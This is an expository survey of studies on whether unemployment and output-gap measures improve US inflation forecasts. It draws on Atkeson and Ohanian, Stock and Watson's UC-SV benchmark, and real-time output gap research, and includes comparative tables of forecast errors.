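The second model added earlier values of unemployment and inflation, much as Stock and Watson had done. The third replaced unemployment with an index of 85 activity indicators, a version of Stock and Watson's index, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago has published since 2001 as the Chicago Fed National Activity Index. Atkeson and Ohanian forecast the CPI, the core CPI and the PCE index.

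Clement reports that the naive forecast was 88% more accurate than the textbook model, which appears to mean that the model's RMSE was 1.88 times as large. The naive forecast was at least 4% more accurate than the activity-index model and about as accurate as the unemployment model with lags. Stock and Watson count 264 combinations of inflation measure, predictor and lags in the paper, with relative RMSEs from 0.99 to 1.94. The best combination beat the naive forecast by only 1%, and a forecaster in 1984 would not have known which one to pick.

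Atkeson and Ohanian also examined the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets interest rates. The Fed keeps these forecasts, known as the Greenbook, confidential for several years, so the comparison covers only 1984 to 1996. The Greenbook's RMSE relative to the naive forecast was 1.01. The staff use Phillips curve models but also judgment and many other sources, so this result can't isolate the value of unemployment. It does show that the Fed's large, well-informed staff predicted inflation no more accurately than the naive forecast, which requires only one number.

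### Why the models lost

According to Stock and Watson's survey, the unemployment forecast and the AR model were about equally accurate on average over 1984–1999, and the naive forecast beat both. The AR model contains no unemployment data, so it must have lost because of how it uses past inflation. It starts from the latest quarter and estimates several coefficients, while the naive forecast starts from the average of the past four quarters. Adding unemployment to the AR model made little difference to its accuracy, so unemployment was not the main reason the unemployment forecast lost.

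This explanation does not work for the textbook model, which starts from the same four-quarter average as the naive forecast. Its problem was the adjustment for unemployment, as shown by two scatter plots in Atkeson and Ohanian's paper of unemployment against the change in GDP deflator inflation over the following year. The line for 1960 to 1983, which puts the NAIRU at about 6%, predicts that inflation will rise by about a percentage point when unemployment is 4%. The line for 1984 to 1999 is much flatter and, in Clement's account, predicts a rise of only a quarter of a percentage point at 4%.

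A forecaster in the 1990s did not have the flatter line. Estimates at the time still relied heavily on data from the 1970s and early 1980s, so they implied large adjustments whenever unemployment was far from 6%. Inflation had also become so stable that the naive forecast left little error to remove. Its RMSE for core CPI inflation in 1993–2000 was only 0.34 percentage points, according to later calculations by Fisher, Liu and Zhou, and a mistaken adjustment of one point is about three times that size. Even a correct slope would have helped little in those years, since a quarter-point adjustment can only slightly improve forecasts that miss by a third of a point.

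### Low unemployment without the predicted inflation

The largest of these mistaken adjustments came in the late 1990s. Most economists then put the NAIRU close to 6%, according to the think tank CEPR, yet unemployment averaged 4.0% in 2000 without a noticeable rise in inflation. This is truer of core inflation than of the overall CPI, which rose faster in 1999 and 2000 as oil prices recovered. But standard Phillips curves had been predicting higher inflation since the mid-1990s.

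Brayton, Roberts and Williams of the Federal Reserve Board measured the Phillips curve's forecasting failure in *What's Happened to the Phillips Curve?* (1999). Even in conditional forecasts, their equation, which resembled Gordon's triangle model, overpredicted four-quarter CPI inflation by as much as 1.3 percentage points, though its errors should have stayed within 0.9 points 95% of the time. Falling import and energy prices did not fully explain the gap. Estimates using data through 1989 had shown no sign of instability, and Brayton and colleagues wrote that an analyst at that date could reasonably have called the relationship stable.

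They then allowed the NAIRU to change once, at whatever date fitted the data best. For the CPI, the estimate fell from 6.1% to 4.8% at the end of 1994. If unemployment is 4.5% and the slope is −0.5, the predicted rise in inflation is 0.8 points with a NAIRU of 6.1% but only 0.15 points with a NAIRU of 4.8%. A forecaster who kept the old NAIRU would have overpredicted inflation year after year, even with the right slope. However, the new estimate came from the same forecast errors it was supposed to explain, and it varied widely with the price index, falling as low as 3.2% for the prices charged by nonfarm businesses.

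Faster productivity growth could have lowered the NAIRU. When output per hour grows faster, the same raises add less to the cost of each unit, so firms can pay them with smaller price increases. The effect fades once workers win raises that reflect their higher productivity, but until then the economy can run at lower unemployment without rising inflation. Lansing, of the San Francisco Fed, cites two studies from 2001 and 2002 that found evidence of this link.

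This account of the period is plausible, but it would not have helped forecasters much. Stock and Watson point out that the productivity growth that held down inflation was not measured at the time. Official statistics showed it only after the forecasts for those years had failed.

Brayton and colleagues preferred an explanation based on the markup, the ratio of prices to the trend in labor costs per unit. The markup was high in the mid-1990s, so firms could absorb higher wages without raising prices as quickly. Adding the markup made their equation look much more stable, but they added it after seeing the problem, and related equations later forecast poorly. Stock and Watson report that two models with the output gap and labor's share of income, a close relative of the markup, had RMSEs between 1.17 and 3.26 times a univariate benchmark's after 1985.

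Another possibility is that unemployment exaggerated how tight the economy was. Capacity utilization, which measures how fully factories use their equipment, stayed near its historical average in the late 1990s and so did not imply a sharp rise in inflation. Brayton and colleagues found that it predicted inflation better than unemployment did in those years but not over 1955 to 1998 as a whole, so a forecaster would have needed to know in advance when to switch measures. Stock and Watson (1999) also cite two studies in which other measures of economic activity did much better than unemployment in 1997 and 1998.

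### Other periods and other price indexes

In *When can we forecast inflation?*, Fisher, Liu and Zhou (2002) tested how much Atkeson and Ohanian's choices had affected their result. They extended the comparison back to 1977 and divided it into three periods. For each forecast, they estimated Phillips curve models with activity indexes on the latest fifteen years of data. The table shows the RMSE of the best Phillips curve model in each period relative to that of the naive forecast, for inflation one year ahead.

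| Inflation measure | 1977–1984 | 1985–1992 | 1993–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Core CPI | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| PCE | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Core PCE | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.75 |

These figures overstate the Phillips curve's forecasting ability, because Fisher, Liu and Zhou could identify the best model only afterwards. Even with that hindsight, the clear advantage it had on most measures in 1977–1984 almost disappeared in 1985–1992. In the last column, a Phillips curve cut the RMSE by a quarter for core PCE inflation but raised it by 11% for core CPI inflation, although both indexes cover American consumer prices over the same eight years. A result that changes this much with the price index is weak evidence for or against any general claim about unemployment or slack.

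Two years ahead, the same study's results were more favorable to the Phillips curve on the whole, but not consistently so, although Lansing summarizes them as showing that the naive forecast consistently did worse. For core PCE inflation in 1985–1992, even the best model had an RMSE 22% higher than the naive forecast's. Staiger, Stock and Watson had found in 1997 that forecasts from unemployment did worse at two years than at one, so a longer horizon does not reliably improve Phillips curve forecasts.

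### Forecasting the direction of inflation

Atkeson and Ohanian found that the Phillips curve forecasts they tested predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip. The naive forecast always predicts no change, so a Phillips curve that predicted the direction better than chance would have been useful even if its numerical forecasts were no better.

Fisher, Liu and Zhou disagreed. Over 1977 to 2000, the median forecast from their models correctly predicted the direction of change in inflation one year ahead between 61% and 71% of the time, depending on the price index. For 1985 to 2000, which is closer to Atkeson and Ohanian's period, the range was 56% to 70%. Those sixteen years contain only about sixteen separate one-year periods. The success rate from sixteen coin flips has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points around 50%, so a rate of 60% could easily be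 luck, and even 70% is not conclusive. A coin flip is also a weak benchmark, because inflation fell from over 10% in 1980 to about 2% in the late 1990s, and a forecaster who always predicted a fall might have beaten it too.

They also tested whether the Phillips curve's predicted direction could improve the naive forecast, by moving that forecast up or down by a small fraction of the typical recent change in inflation. For 1985 to 2000, the best version reduced the RMSE by 1% to 7% one year ahead and by 5% to 9% two years ahead. These gains are modest, and the best version was again chosen afterwards. But the method avoids the textbook model's main fault, because it limits how far an outdated slope or NAIRU can move the forecast.

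### Whether to abandon the search

Atkeson and Ohanian concluded from their results that the search for another Phillips curve forecasting model "should be abandoned". Stock and Watson reviewed the replies and judged that the factual claims behind this conclusion were largely accurate. Their own 2003 study of more predictors confirmed that the naive forecast was the most accurate one year ahead for 1985 to 1999.

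The best argument for giving up the search is that it was almost bound to produce false successes. Economists can choose among dozens of activity measures, several price indexes and many lag structures, and some combination will beat the naive forecast over any given period. *In search of a robust inflation forecast* (Brave and Fisher, 2004) found that in some periods at least one model did beat the naive forecast, but it was never the same model, so forecasters had no reason to expect the latest successful model to keep working.

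Brave and Fisher also found that certain weighted averages of forecasts from many models consistently beat the naive forecast at both one and two years, although Stock and Watson describe the success as limited to 1993–2000. Averaging helps because the errors of different models partly cancel out, and because the forecaster no longer has to choose a single best model. Gavin and Kliesen later reported that, for 1983 to 2007, forecasts from indexes that summarize many series had RMSEs 5% to 12% below those of both the naive forecast and an AR model. Atkeson and Ohanian had advised economists to stop looking for this kind of improvement, but it came from a broad set of data and does not show that the unemployment rate on its own helps predict inflation.

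Their evidence was also too limited to rule out all future models. It covered about fifteen separate years, none with a recession as deep as that of 1982, when the Phillips curve had been most useful. The evidence better supports Lansing's narrower reading of the conclusion, that policymakers should be very skeptical of arguments for changing interest rates that rest on one particular version of the Phillips curve.

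Economists could not safely rely on the naive forecast either. In 2007 Stock and Watson showed that it beat other univariate forecasts, including their UC-SV model, only at the one-year horizon and only in the period Atkeson and Ohanian had studied. It does well when inflation is stable, and poorly when inflation changes direction and keeps moving. Fisher, Liu and Zhou calculated that its RMSE for CPI inflation was 0.7 percentage points in 1993–2000 but 2.7 points in 1977–1984, when the best Phillips curve model's error was almost a third lower.

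## One data set, 192 forecasting procedures: results by period, 1960 to 2007

By 2007 economists had published many tests of Phillips curve forecasts, but the results were hard to compare. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian, for example, reported that an index summarizing 30 predictors reduced the RMSE by 20% for 1983 to 2003. Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei tested ten versions of the Phillips curve for 1985 to 2002 and found no improvement over past inflation alone. The two teams used different benchmarks and periods. Inoue and Kilian compared their forecasts with those of an AR model, which did poorly in those years, and their test included 1983, the end of the disinflation, during which Phillips curve forecasts had done well.

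In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson compared competing forecasting methods on a single data set. They used quarterly American data from the start of 1953 to the start of 2008 and forecast five measures of inflation: the CPI, the PCE index, the core version of each, and the GDP deflator. They tested 157 models and 35 ways of combining forecasts, or 192 procedures in all. Some models used past inflation alone. Others added unemployment or another measure of economic activity, and a smaller group used predictors such as interest rates and exchange rates.

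Each procedure forecast average inflation over the next four quarters. Stock and Watson required at least 40 quarters of data to estimate a model, so they have only a few univariate results for 1960–1967, and the unemployment results begin in 1968. They used revised data throughout, which may overstate how well some of the activity measures forecast inflation.

### How the UC-SV model works

Stock and Watson compared every procedure with the UC-SV model, a univariate benchmark that they had introduced a year earlier. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, treat each quarter's inflation as the sum of two parts:

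*inflation = trend + noise*

*trend = last quarter's trend + trend shock*

Noise lasts for one quarter. If the trend is 3% and noise adds one percentage point, inflation is 4% this quarter, but the forecast for next quarter is still 3%. A trend shock of one point raises the forecast for every later quarter by a point. Future noise and trend shocks are as likely to be positive as negative, so the model's forecast for the coming year is the current trend.

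The difficulty is that a forecaster observes only the sum. When inflation jumps, the forecaster has to estimate how much of the jump belongs to the trend. If the typical sizes of noise and trend shocks never change, the best estimate settles down to a simple rule:

*new trend estimate = old trend estimate + k × (latest inflation − old trend estimate)*

The number *k* lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when trend shocks are large compared with noise. Suppose the estimated trend is 3% and inflation jumps to 5%. The forecast rises to 4.5% if *k* is 0.75, but only to 3.7% if *k* is 0.35. Stock and Watson's estimates imply a *k* close to 0.75 for 1970–1983 and close to 0.35 for 1984–2004. In his comment published with Stock and Watson's survey, Adrian Pagan noted that companies widely use the same kind of rule to forecast demand for their products.

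The "stochastic volatility" part of the model lets *k* change by allowing the typical sizes of the trend shocks and the noise to drift up or down each quarter. After several large and lasting movements in inflation, the estimated volatility of the trend rises, and the forecast responds more strongly to the latest figure. If jumps in inflation keep reversing, the estimated volatility of the noise rises, and the forecast responds less.

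One preset number controls how fast the two volatilities can drift. Stock and Watson acknowledged in their 2007 paper that they had chosen it using the full data set, so their UC-SV forecasts were not strictly pseudo out-of-sample, and the benchmark had a small advantage from hindsight.

Pagan's more basic objection was that nothing in the model keeps the trend within bounds. If inflation really behaved this way, no central bank could hold it near a target for long, so he thought the model made sense only over short periods. This matters less for a forecast one year ahead than for a thirty-year simulation.

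### Smaller errors and fewer ways to improve on them

For the GDP deflator, Stock and Watson estimate that the typical shock to trend inflation was about 0.5 percentage points from the mid-1950s to 1970, nearly 1.5 points from then until 1983, and less than 0.2 points by the early 2000s. The typical size of the noise hardly changed.

These changes help explain the finding in the paper's title. Inflation became easier to forecast in the sense that both models' errors shrank. The AR model's RMSE for the GDP deflator one year ahead fell from 1.89 points in 1970–1983 to 0.62 points in 1984–2004, and the unemployment model's RMSE also fell by more than half. But the unemployment model's RMSE relative to the AR model's rose from 0.94 to 1.22, and from 0.78 to 1.33 for forecasts two years ahead. The unemployment model therefore improved on the univariate forecast only in the earlier period, when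 inflation was erratic.

Errors fell mostly because shocks to the trend became smaller. In a version of the model with fixed volatilities for each period, the mean squared error one year ahead was 1.99 before 1984, of which 1.57 came from trend shocks that occurred after the forecast was made. After 1984, the total was 0.35, of which these shocks contributed 0.13.

The steadier trend also explains why the naive forecast did so well in the years Atkeson and Ohanian studied. With *k* = 0.35, the past four quarters get 82% of the weight in the trend estimate, spread fairly evenly. The naive forecast gives each of those quarters 25%, so the two forecasts are usually close. With *k* = 0.75, the latest quarter gets 75% of the weight, and the naive forecast responds too slowly.

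AR models had the opposite problem. After 1984 a good forecast had to average inflation over many quarters, which an AR model with only a few lags can't do. Adding lags means estimating more coefficients, which adds error. The simple unemployment equation is an AR model with an extra term, so it has the same defect. Some of the decline in the performance of Phillips curve forecasts therefore had nothing to do with unemployment.

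Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the weights given to past inflation. Charles Nelson and William Schwert had estimated a univariate model on data for 1953 to 1971. In Stock and Watson's tests for 1984–2004, which covered four price indexes and four horizons, this model gave the most accurate forecasts in 11 of 16 cases, ahead of models that used much newer data. Its weights worked well again because the inflation trend had become about as stable as it was before the 1970s.

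Unemployment may also have become less informative. In an equation for the next quarter's inflation, the coefficient on the unemployment gap shrank from −0.37 in 1960–1983 to −0.10 in 1984–2004. When Stock and Watson weighted past inflation as their trend model implies, the coefficient shrank less, from −0.33 to −0.14. In both cases, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a constant coefficient. Measures of economic activity also varied less after the mid-1980s, so even with an unchanged coefficient they would have accounted for less of the movement in inflation.

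A fall in the NAIRU could have spoiled forecasts in the 1990s, but even a forecaster who knew that the NAIRU could move had to estimate where it was. Stock and Watson tested one way to do this, measuring unemployment against a slowly moving trend calculated from past data only. For 1984–2004, this made the forecasts less accurate, raising the relative RMSE from 1.22 to 1.36.

### What unemployment added to CPI forecasts

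The table uses the 2008 results to compare forecasts over shorter periods. The second column gives the UC-SV model's RMSE for the CPI in percentage points, and the next three give other forecasts' RMSEs relative to it. The last column divides the unemployment model's figure by the AR model's, which almost isolates what unemployment added, but not quite, because the two models' lags are chosen separately.

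| Period | UC-SV RMSE | Unemployment model | AR model | Naive forecast | Unemployment ÷ AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1976 | 1.99 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| 1977–1984 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 1985–1992 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1993–2000 | 0.68 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.05 | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 0.98 |

The choice of benchmark can determine whether the unemployment model looks better or worse. In 2001–2007 its RMSE was 36% higher than the UC-SV model's and 19% higher than the naive forecast's, but 2% lower than the AR model's. The AR model uses past inflation without unemployment, so adding unemployment made almost no difference to accuracy. Both models forecast poorly because of how they used past inflation.

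In 1985–1992, adding unemployment to the AR model reduced its RMSE by an eighth, as it had in the two earlier periods. But this only made the model about as accurate as the UC-SV model and the naive forecast. The improvement doesn't show that unemployment would have made the UC-SV model more accurate, because the unemployment term may have partly made up for the AR model's poor use of past inflation.

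Unemployment clearly made CPI forecasts worse only in 1993–2000, when adding it to the AR model raised the RMSE from about 0.70 to 0.87 percentage points. Atkeson and Ohanian's test period, 1984 to 1999, included years in which unemployment improved the forecasts and years in which it worsened them, which is why the models with and without unemployment came out roughly even over the full period.

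Gordon's triangle model had an RMSE relative to the UC-SV model of 0.94 in 1977–1984 and between 1.11 and 1.14 in the three later periods. In 2001–2007 it was much more accurate than the simple unemployment equation, partly because of its supply terms. Without them, its relative RMSE for those years was 1.34.

Each of these periods contains only six to nine separate years, so a ratio of 0.88 in one of them could be luck, but three such periods in a row are more persuasive. The contrast between 1985–1992 and 1993–2000 is also large, although it depends heavily on a single long boom.

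The UC-SV model was hard to beat in this data set. Of 82 CPI results for univariate models, only four had a lower RMSE, and the best of those was 5% lower. The model did less well on the CPI in the 2007 paper, which used a slightly different set-up. In that paper, its RMSE for 1984–2004 was about 3% above the AR model's, while the naive forecast's was about 12% below it. The quarterly CPI fits the model's division of inflation into trend and noise less well than the other price indexes do.

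### Core inflation and the other price indexes

For core CPI, the results for 1993–2000 were far worse. The unemployment model's RMSE was 1.92 times the UC-SV model's, and the AR model's was 1.04 times the UC-SV model's, so adding unemployment raised the AR model's RMSE by 85%.

The ratio is large partly because the benchmark's errors were small. The UC-SV model, which does not use unemployment, had an RMSE for core CPI of only 0.31 percentage points in those years. The unemployment model's RMSE was nearly twice that, at about 0.6 points, though an error of that size would have counted as excellent in the 1970s.

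The results below are the unemployment model's RMSE divided by the AR model's for each of the five price indexes. Stock and Watson had too little data on core prices to test these models for the period before 1977.

| Price index | 1968–1976 | 1977–1984 | 1985–1992 | 1993–2000 | 2001–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| Core CPI | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.85 | 1.06 |
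| PCE | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Core PCE | – | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| GDP deflator | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.12 |

Unemployment improved the AR model's forecasts for every index through 1992 and worsened them for every index in 1993–2000. This consistency rules out a quirk of the CPI as the explanation, although the indexes overlap too heavily to count as five independent confirmations. The pattern also suggests that the break came later than 1984, where many studies split their data. The unemployment model had a lower RMSE than the UC-SV model in 10 of the 13 cases before 1993, but a higher one in all ten cases after that.

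These figures are for equations that Stock and Watson estimated on all the data since the 1950s. The results for core CPI are different when the equations are estimated on ten-year windows. The unemployment model's RMSE relative to the UC-SV model is then 1.52 instead of 0.83 in 1985–1992, and 1.34 instead of 1.92 in 1993–2000. A likely reason is that a ten-year window in the late 1980s consisted largely of the disinflation, which was a poor guide to calmer years, while by the late 1990s the window had dropped those years and the long sample still included them. No one could have known in 1985 that the longer sample would be better for eight years and worse for the next eight.

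### Other measures of activity and combined forecasts

If the unemployment rate was simply a poor measure of slack, another measure should have done better. Stock and Watson tried GDP, industrial production, employment, capacity utilization, housing permits, the rate of unemployment lasting less than five weeks, and the Chicago Fed's activity index. They used most of these in several forms, such as the change over the quarter or the deviation from a trend.

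They concluded that choosing among these measures mattered less than deciding whether to use any of them. The CPI results from equations estimated on all past data show why. With one standard method of choosing lags, 15 versions had enough data for a test in 1977–1984, and all 15 beat the UC-SV model. In 1993–2000, 19 of 20 versions did worse than the UC-SV model. In 2001–2007, all 20 had RMSEs at least 31% higher than the UC-SV model's.

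A measure's past accuracy did not help forecasters choose one, either. The level of housing permits gave the most accurate forecasts of the group in 1977–1984, with a relative RMSE of 0.79, and the least accurate in 2001–2007, at 1.75. Capacity utilization, which some economists preferred to unemployment in the late 1990s, gave less accurate forecasts than unemployment in 1993–2000 when both entered the equation in the same way.

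The Chicago Fed's index, which combines many series, was no more reliable than unemployment. Its relative RMSE for the CPI was slightly better than unemployment's in 1993–2000, at about 1.2, but worse in 2001–2007, at between 1.42 and 1.57. Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler, however, collected 22,849 relative RMSEs for inflation from 52 studies of several countries and found that such indexes had a small average gain over simpler models. But they did not separate the results by sample period, and the quality of the benchmarks changed over time, so the average could easily show a gain even if it had since disappeared.

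Averaging the forecasts of many models had worked well elsewhere in economics. Stock and Watson tried simple averages, medians, averages that gave more weight to models that had recently forecast well, and a rule that always used the model that had recently forecast best. The table shows results for three of these methods for the CPI, again relative to the UC-SV model.

| Method | 1977–1984 | 1985–1992 | 1993–2000 | 2001–2007 |
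|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment model alone | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Average of all activity models | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| Activity model with the best past year | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| UC-SV or triangle model, whichever had the better past year | – | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The simple average was more accurate than the unemployment model in every period, but less accurate than the UC-SV model after 1992. In the late 1990s most measures of activity pointed to higher inflation, so the models shared much of their error, and averaging could not remove the shared part. Weighting the forecasts in more elaborate ways made little difference.

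Picking the model with the best recent record produced the best result in the table, 0.74 for 1977–1984, and the worst, 1.56 for 2001–2007. The rule in the last row was meant to use the triangle model only when it was forecasting well. It never beat the UC-SV model, because a good year for the triangle model did not reliably predict another.

Averaging was more useful for core CPI, where it protected against large errors. The unemployment model's 1.92 for 1993–2000 compares with 1.02 for the average of all activity models. A forecaster who used the average would have avoided nearly all of the unemployment model's excess error, but would not have improved on past inflation alone. Stock and Watson left out survey forecasts, which had done well in other tests, because they wanted to learn how to improve models.

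### When unemployment was far from its trend

The results by period still average together very different years. Stock and Watson tracked the errors quarter by quarter and found that the triangle model and the simple unemployment equation both did relatively well in the early 1980s, in the early 1990s and around 1999, but badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. They called this performance "episodic" and looked for something the good episodes had in common.

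They plotted each model's relative RMSE against the unemployment gap, the difference between the unemployment rate and its long-run trend. Both models did worse than the UC-SV model when unemployment was close to its trend, and substantially better when it was more than 1.5 percentage points away in either direction. The one exception was the triangle model at the lowest unemployment gaps, where there were few observations.

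Other explanations for the models' accuracy fitted less well. The change in unemployment over the past year was less closely related to accuracy than the gap. Fisher, Liu and Zhou had suggested that Phillips curves do better when inflation is volatile, but Stock and Watson found only limited support for this. The models' worst quarters came when inflation was barely changing, but in most cases their best quarters did not coincide with large changes in inflation.

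A simple calculation shows why this pattern is plausible. Suppose the true slope is −0.4 and a forecaster knows it but puts the NAIRU one point too high. In normal times, with unemployment at the true NAIRU, the equation wrongly adds 0.4 points to the inflation forecast, and a univariate forecast is better. In a deep recession, with unemployment three points above the true NAIRU, inflation falls by 1.2 points. The univariate forecast misses that entire fall, while the equation predicts a fall of 0.8 and is wrong by only 0.4.

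The evidence for a threshold of 1.5 points was nevertheless weak. Unemployment is rarely that far from its trend, so the many points in the plots came from a few episodes. Each point was also an average of errors over 15 neighboring quarters, which made the pattern look smoother than the underlying data. The success around 1999 may have been partly luck, because oil prices recovered and pushed up inflation while unemployment was low.

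The trend was a more serious problem. Stock and Watson calculated it with data from after each date as well as before, so a forecaster at the time could not have known the gap. They said the pattern could not yet be used to improve forecasts. Economists would have to test it on later data, with a measure of the gap available at the time.

Stock and Watson first presented the paper in June 2008, early in a recession, and asked what a forecaster should do who learned that unemployment would jump by two percentage points in the next quarter. Most of the formal evidence implied that the forecaster should ignore the news. The line that Staiger, Stock and Watson had fitted to data for 1962–1995 implied cutting the inflation forecast by 0.9 percentage points. Stock and Watson suspected that a working forecaster would still lower the inflation forecast for the next year or two, and they thought the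 results for large unemployment gaps might justify this.

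## Forecasting with the data available at the time

Forecasters can use Stock and Watson's finding that Phillips curves forecast best when unemployment is far from its trend only if they know the trend. BLS usually publishes the unemployment rate within about a week of the end of the month and later revises it only slightly, mainly when it updates its seasonal adjustments. But economists have to estimate the NAIRU and potential output, the level of output the economy can sustain, and their estimates for a given quarter can keep changing for years.

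In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden (2003) reconstructed what a forecaster would have seen in early 1969. They used the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard formula for fitting a smooth trend to output data. With the data available at the time, the filter put output below trend for the previous two years, which implied that inflation would fall. With data through 1999, it puts output above trend during 1968, which implies that inflation would rise, as it did in 1969. The error was in the opposite direction for early 1996, when output appeared to be above trend at the time but below trend in retrospect.

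Such estimates change because statistical agencies revise the output figures and because a trend depends partly on later output. Suppose an economist measures the trend as the average of output last year, this year and next year. Output was 103 last year and is 106 this year, and the economist expects 109 next year. The trend is then 106 and the output gap is zero. If a recession cuts next year's output to 103, this year's trend becomes 104 and the gap becomes +2, although nobody has revised this year's output.

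Orphanides and van Norden (2002) found in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* that data revisions contributed to changes in output-gap estimates, but most of the changes came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a data series. Better first estimates of GDP would therefore have helped only a little.

### How precisely economists know the NAIRU

Estimates of the NAIRU are also very uncertain. Using the GDP deflator, Staiger and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 4.3% to 7.3% for the mid-1990s. The narrowest interval among their eight price indexes was 4.8% to 6.6%. Unemployment was about 5.6% in 1995, within both intervals, so the data could not show whether the labor market was tight or slack.

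They built each interval by testing one possible NAIRU after another. To test 6%, for example, they subtracted 6 from the unemployment rate and regressed the change in inflation on the resulting gap, with a constant. If 6% is the true NAIRU, a gap of zero should leave inflation unchanged, so the constant should be close to zero. They rejected 6% if the constant was too far from zero to be explained by chance. The interval contains every value they did not reject.

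Many values could not be ruled out because inflation has held steady at very different unemployment rates. In nine years between 1963 and 1995, inflation changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The unemployment rate in the year before each of these ranged from 3.8% to 7.5%.

The intervals are also conditional on the model, and different models can give quite different estimates. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, put the NAIRU for January 1980 at 6.2% if it never changed, 7.3% if it moved smoothly and 8.8% if it could jump twice. Unemployment that month was 6.3%, so the gap was +0.1, −1.0 or −2.5 percentage points. With a slope of −0.4, the predicted rise in inflation would be roughly zero, 0.4 or 1.0 points. The estimates differed this much even with data through 1994, fourteen years later.

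### Why a forecaster may not need the NAIRU

Uncertainty about the NAIRU has little effect on the accuracy of inflation forecasts for the next year. Staiger and colleagues imagined three forecasters who assumed NAIRUs of 4.5%, 5.5% and 6.5%. Each re-estimated the equation and made a new forecast every quarter from 1984 to 1994. Their RMSEs differed by about a tenth of the size of a typical error. The assumed NAIRU mattered more at a longer horizon. At the end of 1995, the forecasts for 1997 that assumed 4.5% and 6.5% differed by up to 0.7 percentage points.

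If the regression includes a constant, the assumed NAIRU affects the form of the equation but not its forecasts. In the earlier equation, the change in inflation is 3.0 − 0.5*u*. An economist who assumes a NAIRU of 4.5% would write this as 0.75 − 0.5(*u* − 4.5), and one who assumes 6.5% would write it as −0.25 − 0.5(*u* − 6.5). At 5% unemployment, both versions predict that inflation will rise by half a point.

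The three imaginary forecasters did not have this protection, because their equations had no constant. Their forecasts probably stayed close because the estimated slope adjusted. Suppose inflation rises by half a point after 5% unemployment and falls by half a point after 7%, so that the true NAIRU is 6% and the true slope is −0.5. A forecaster who assumes a NAIRU of 5% and fits a line without a constant will estimate a slope of −0.25. At 6% unemployment, that forecaster predicts a fall of 0.25 points when inflation will not change. With the same wrong NAIRU and the true slope, the error would be 0.5 points.

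A constant in the forecasting equation can correct for a NAIRU that is unknown but fixed. If the NAIRU falls, as it seems to have done in the 1990s, the estimated constant adjusts only slowly, and the forecasts are too high in the meantime. A forecaster can put the unemployment rate straight into the equation, but GDP grows over time, so its level is of little use without an estimate of its trend.

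### Twelve output gaps, with and without hindsight

Orphanides and van Norden (2004) tested how much this matters in a later version of their forecasting paper, published in 2005. They calculated the output gap in twelve ways, including straight and curved trend lines, smoothing filters, and models that estimate the trend and the cycle together. Two of the models also used inflation to help estimate the trend. For every quarter from 1969, they recalculated each gap from the GDP figures published at the time, using an archive kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

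Depending on the method, the first and final estimates of the gap had opposite signs in 28% to 61% of quarters. The typical revision was 0.6 to 1.6 times the size of the typical movement in the gap. With some methods, such as the straight-line trend, the two estimates moved closely together but at different levels, an error that a regression's constant can partly absorb.

They then forecast CPI inflation over the next year, using "final" gaps, which are estimated with hindsight, and "real-time" gaps, which are not. With final gaps, all twelve methods beat an AR model over 1969–2002, with relative RMSEs from 0.86 to 0.98. The table gives relative RMSEs, converted from the study's mean squared errors, for four of the methods in each half of the period.

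| Method | 1969–1983, final | 1969–1983, real-time | 1984–2002, final | 1984–2002, real-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Hodrick-Prescott filter | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Kuttner's model of output and inflation | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Band-pass filter | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

After 1983, forecasts using any of the twelve final gaps were still more accurate than the AR model's, although some were better by less than 1%. With real-time gaps, eleven of the twelve produced less accurate forecasts than the AR model. The exception was the band-pass filter, which keeps only the movements in output that last between one and a half and eight years, but its success depended on how far ahead the forecasts were made. A forecaster in 1984 also had no obvious reason to choose it over the other eleven.

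Bad estimates of the gap probably do not fully explain the later failure. In 1969–1983, real-time estimates also contained errors, yet forecasts using eleven of the twelve real-time gaps were more accurate than the AR benchmark. This comparison somewhat overstates the gaps' usefulness, because the real-time tests also chose the number of lags again each quarter, which made the benchmark less accurate.

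Output growth provides another check because forecasters can use it without estimating a trend. Over the full period, real-time output growth predicted inflation better than any of the twelve real-time gaps. Adding it to the AR model reduced the RMSE by 17% in 1969–1983 but raised it by 1% in 1984–2002. Predictive power therefore declined after 1983 even for a measure of activity that did not depend on potential output. In their 2003 version, Orphanides and van Norden had concluded that the forecasts were poor mainly because the relationship between the gap and inflation was unstable, and less because of errors in measuring the gap.

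More reliable estimates of the output gap did not solve the problem either. *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap* (Edge and Rudd, 2012) examines the estimates of Federal Reserve staff, who combine several methods with their own judgment. The typical revision was 2.8 percentage points for 1980–1992, larger than the typical movement in the gap, but only 0.7 points for 1996–2006, about half the typical movement. Most purely statistical methods did not improve in this way, so the staff had probably become better at estimating the gap.

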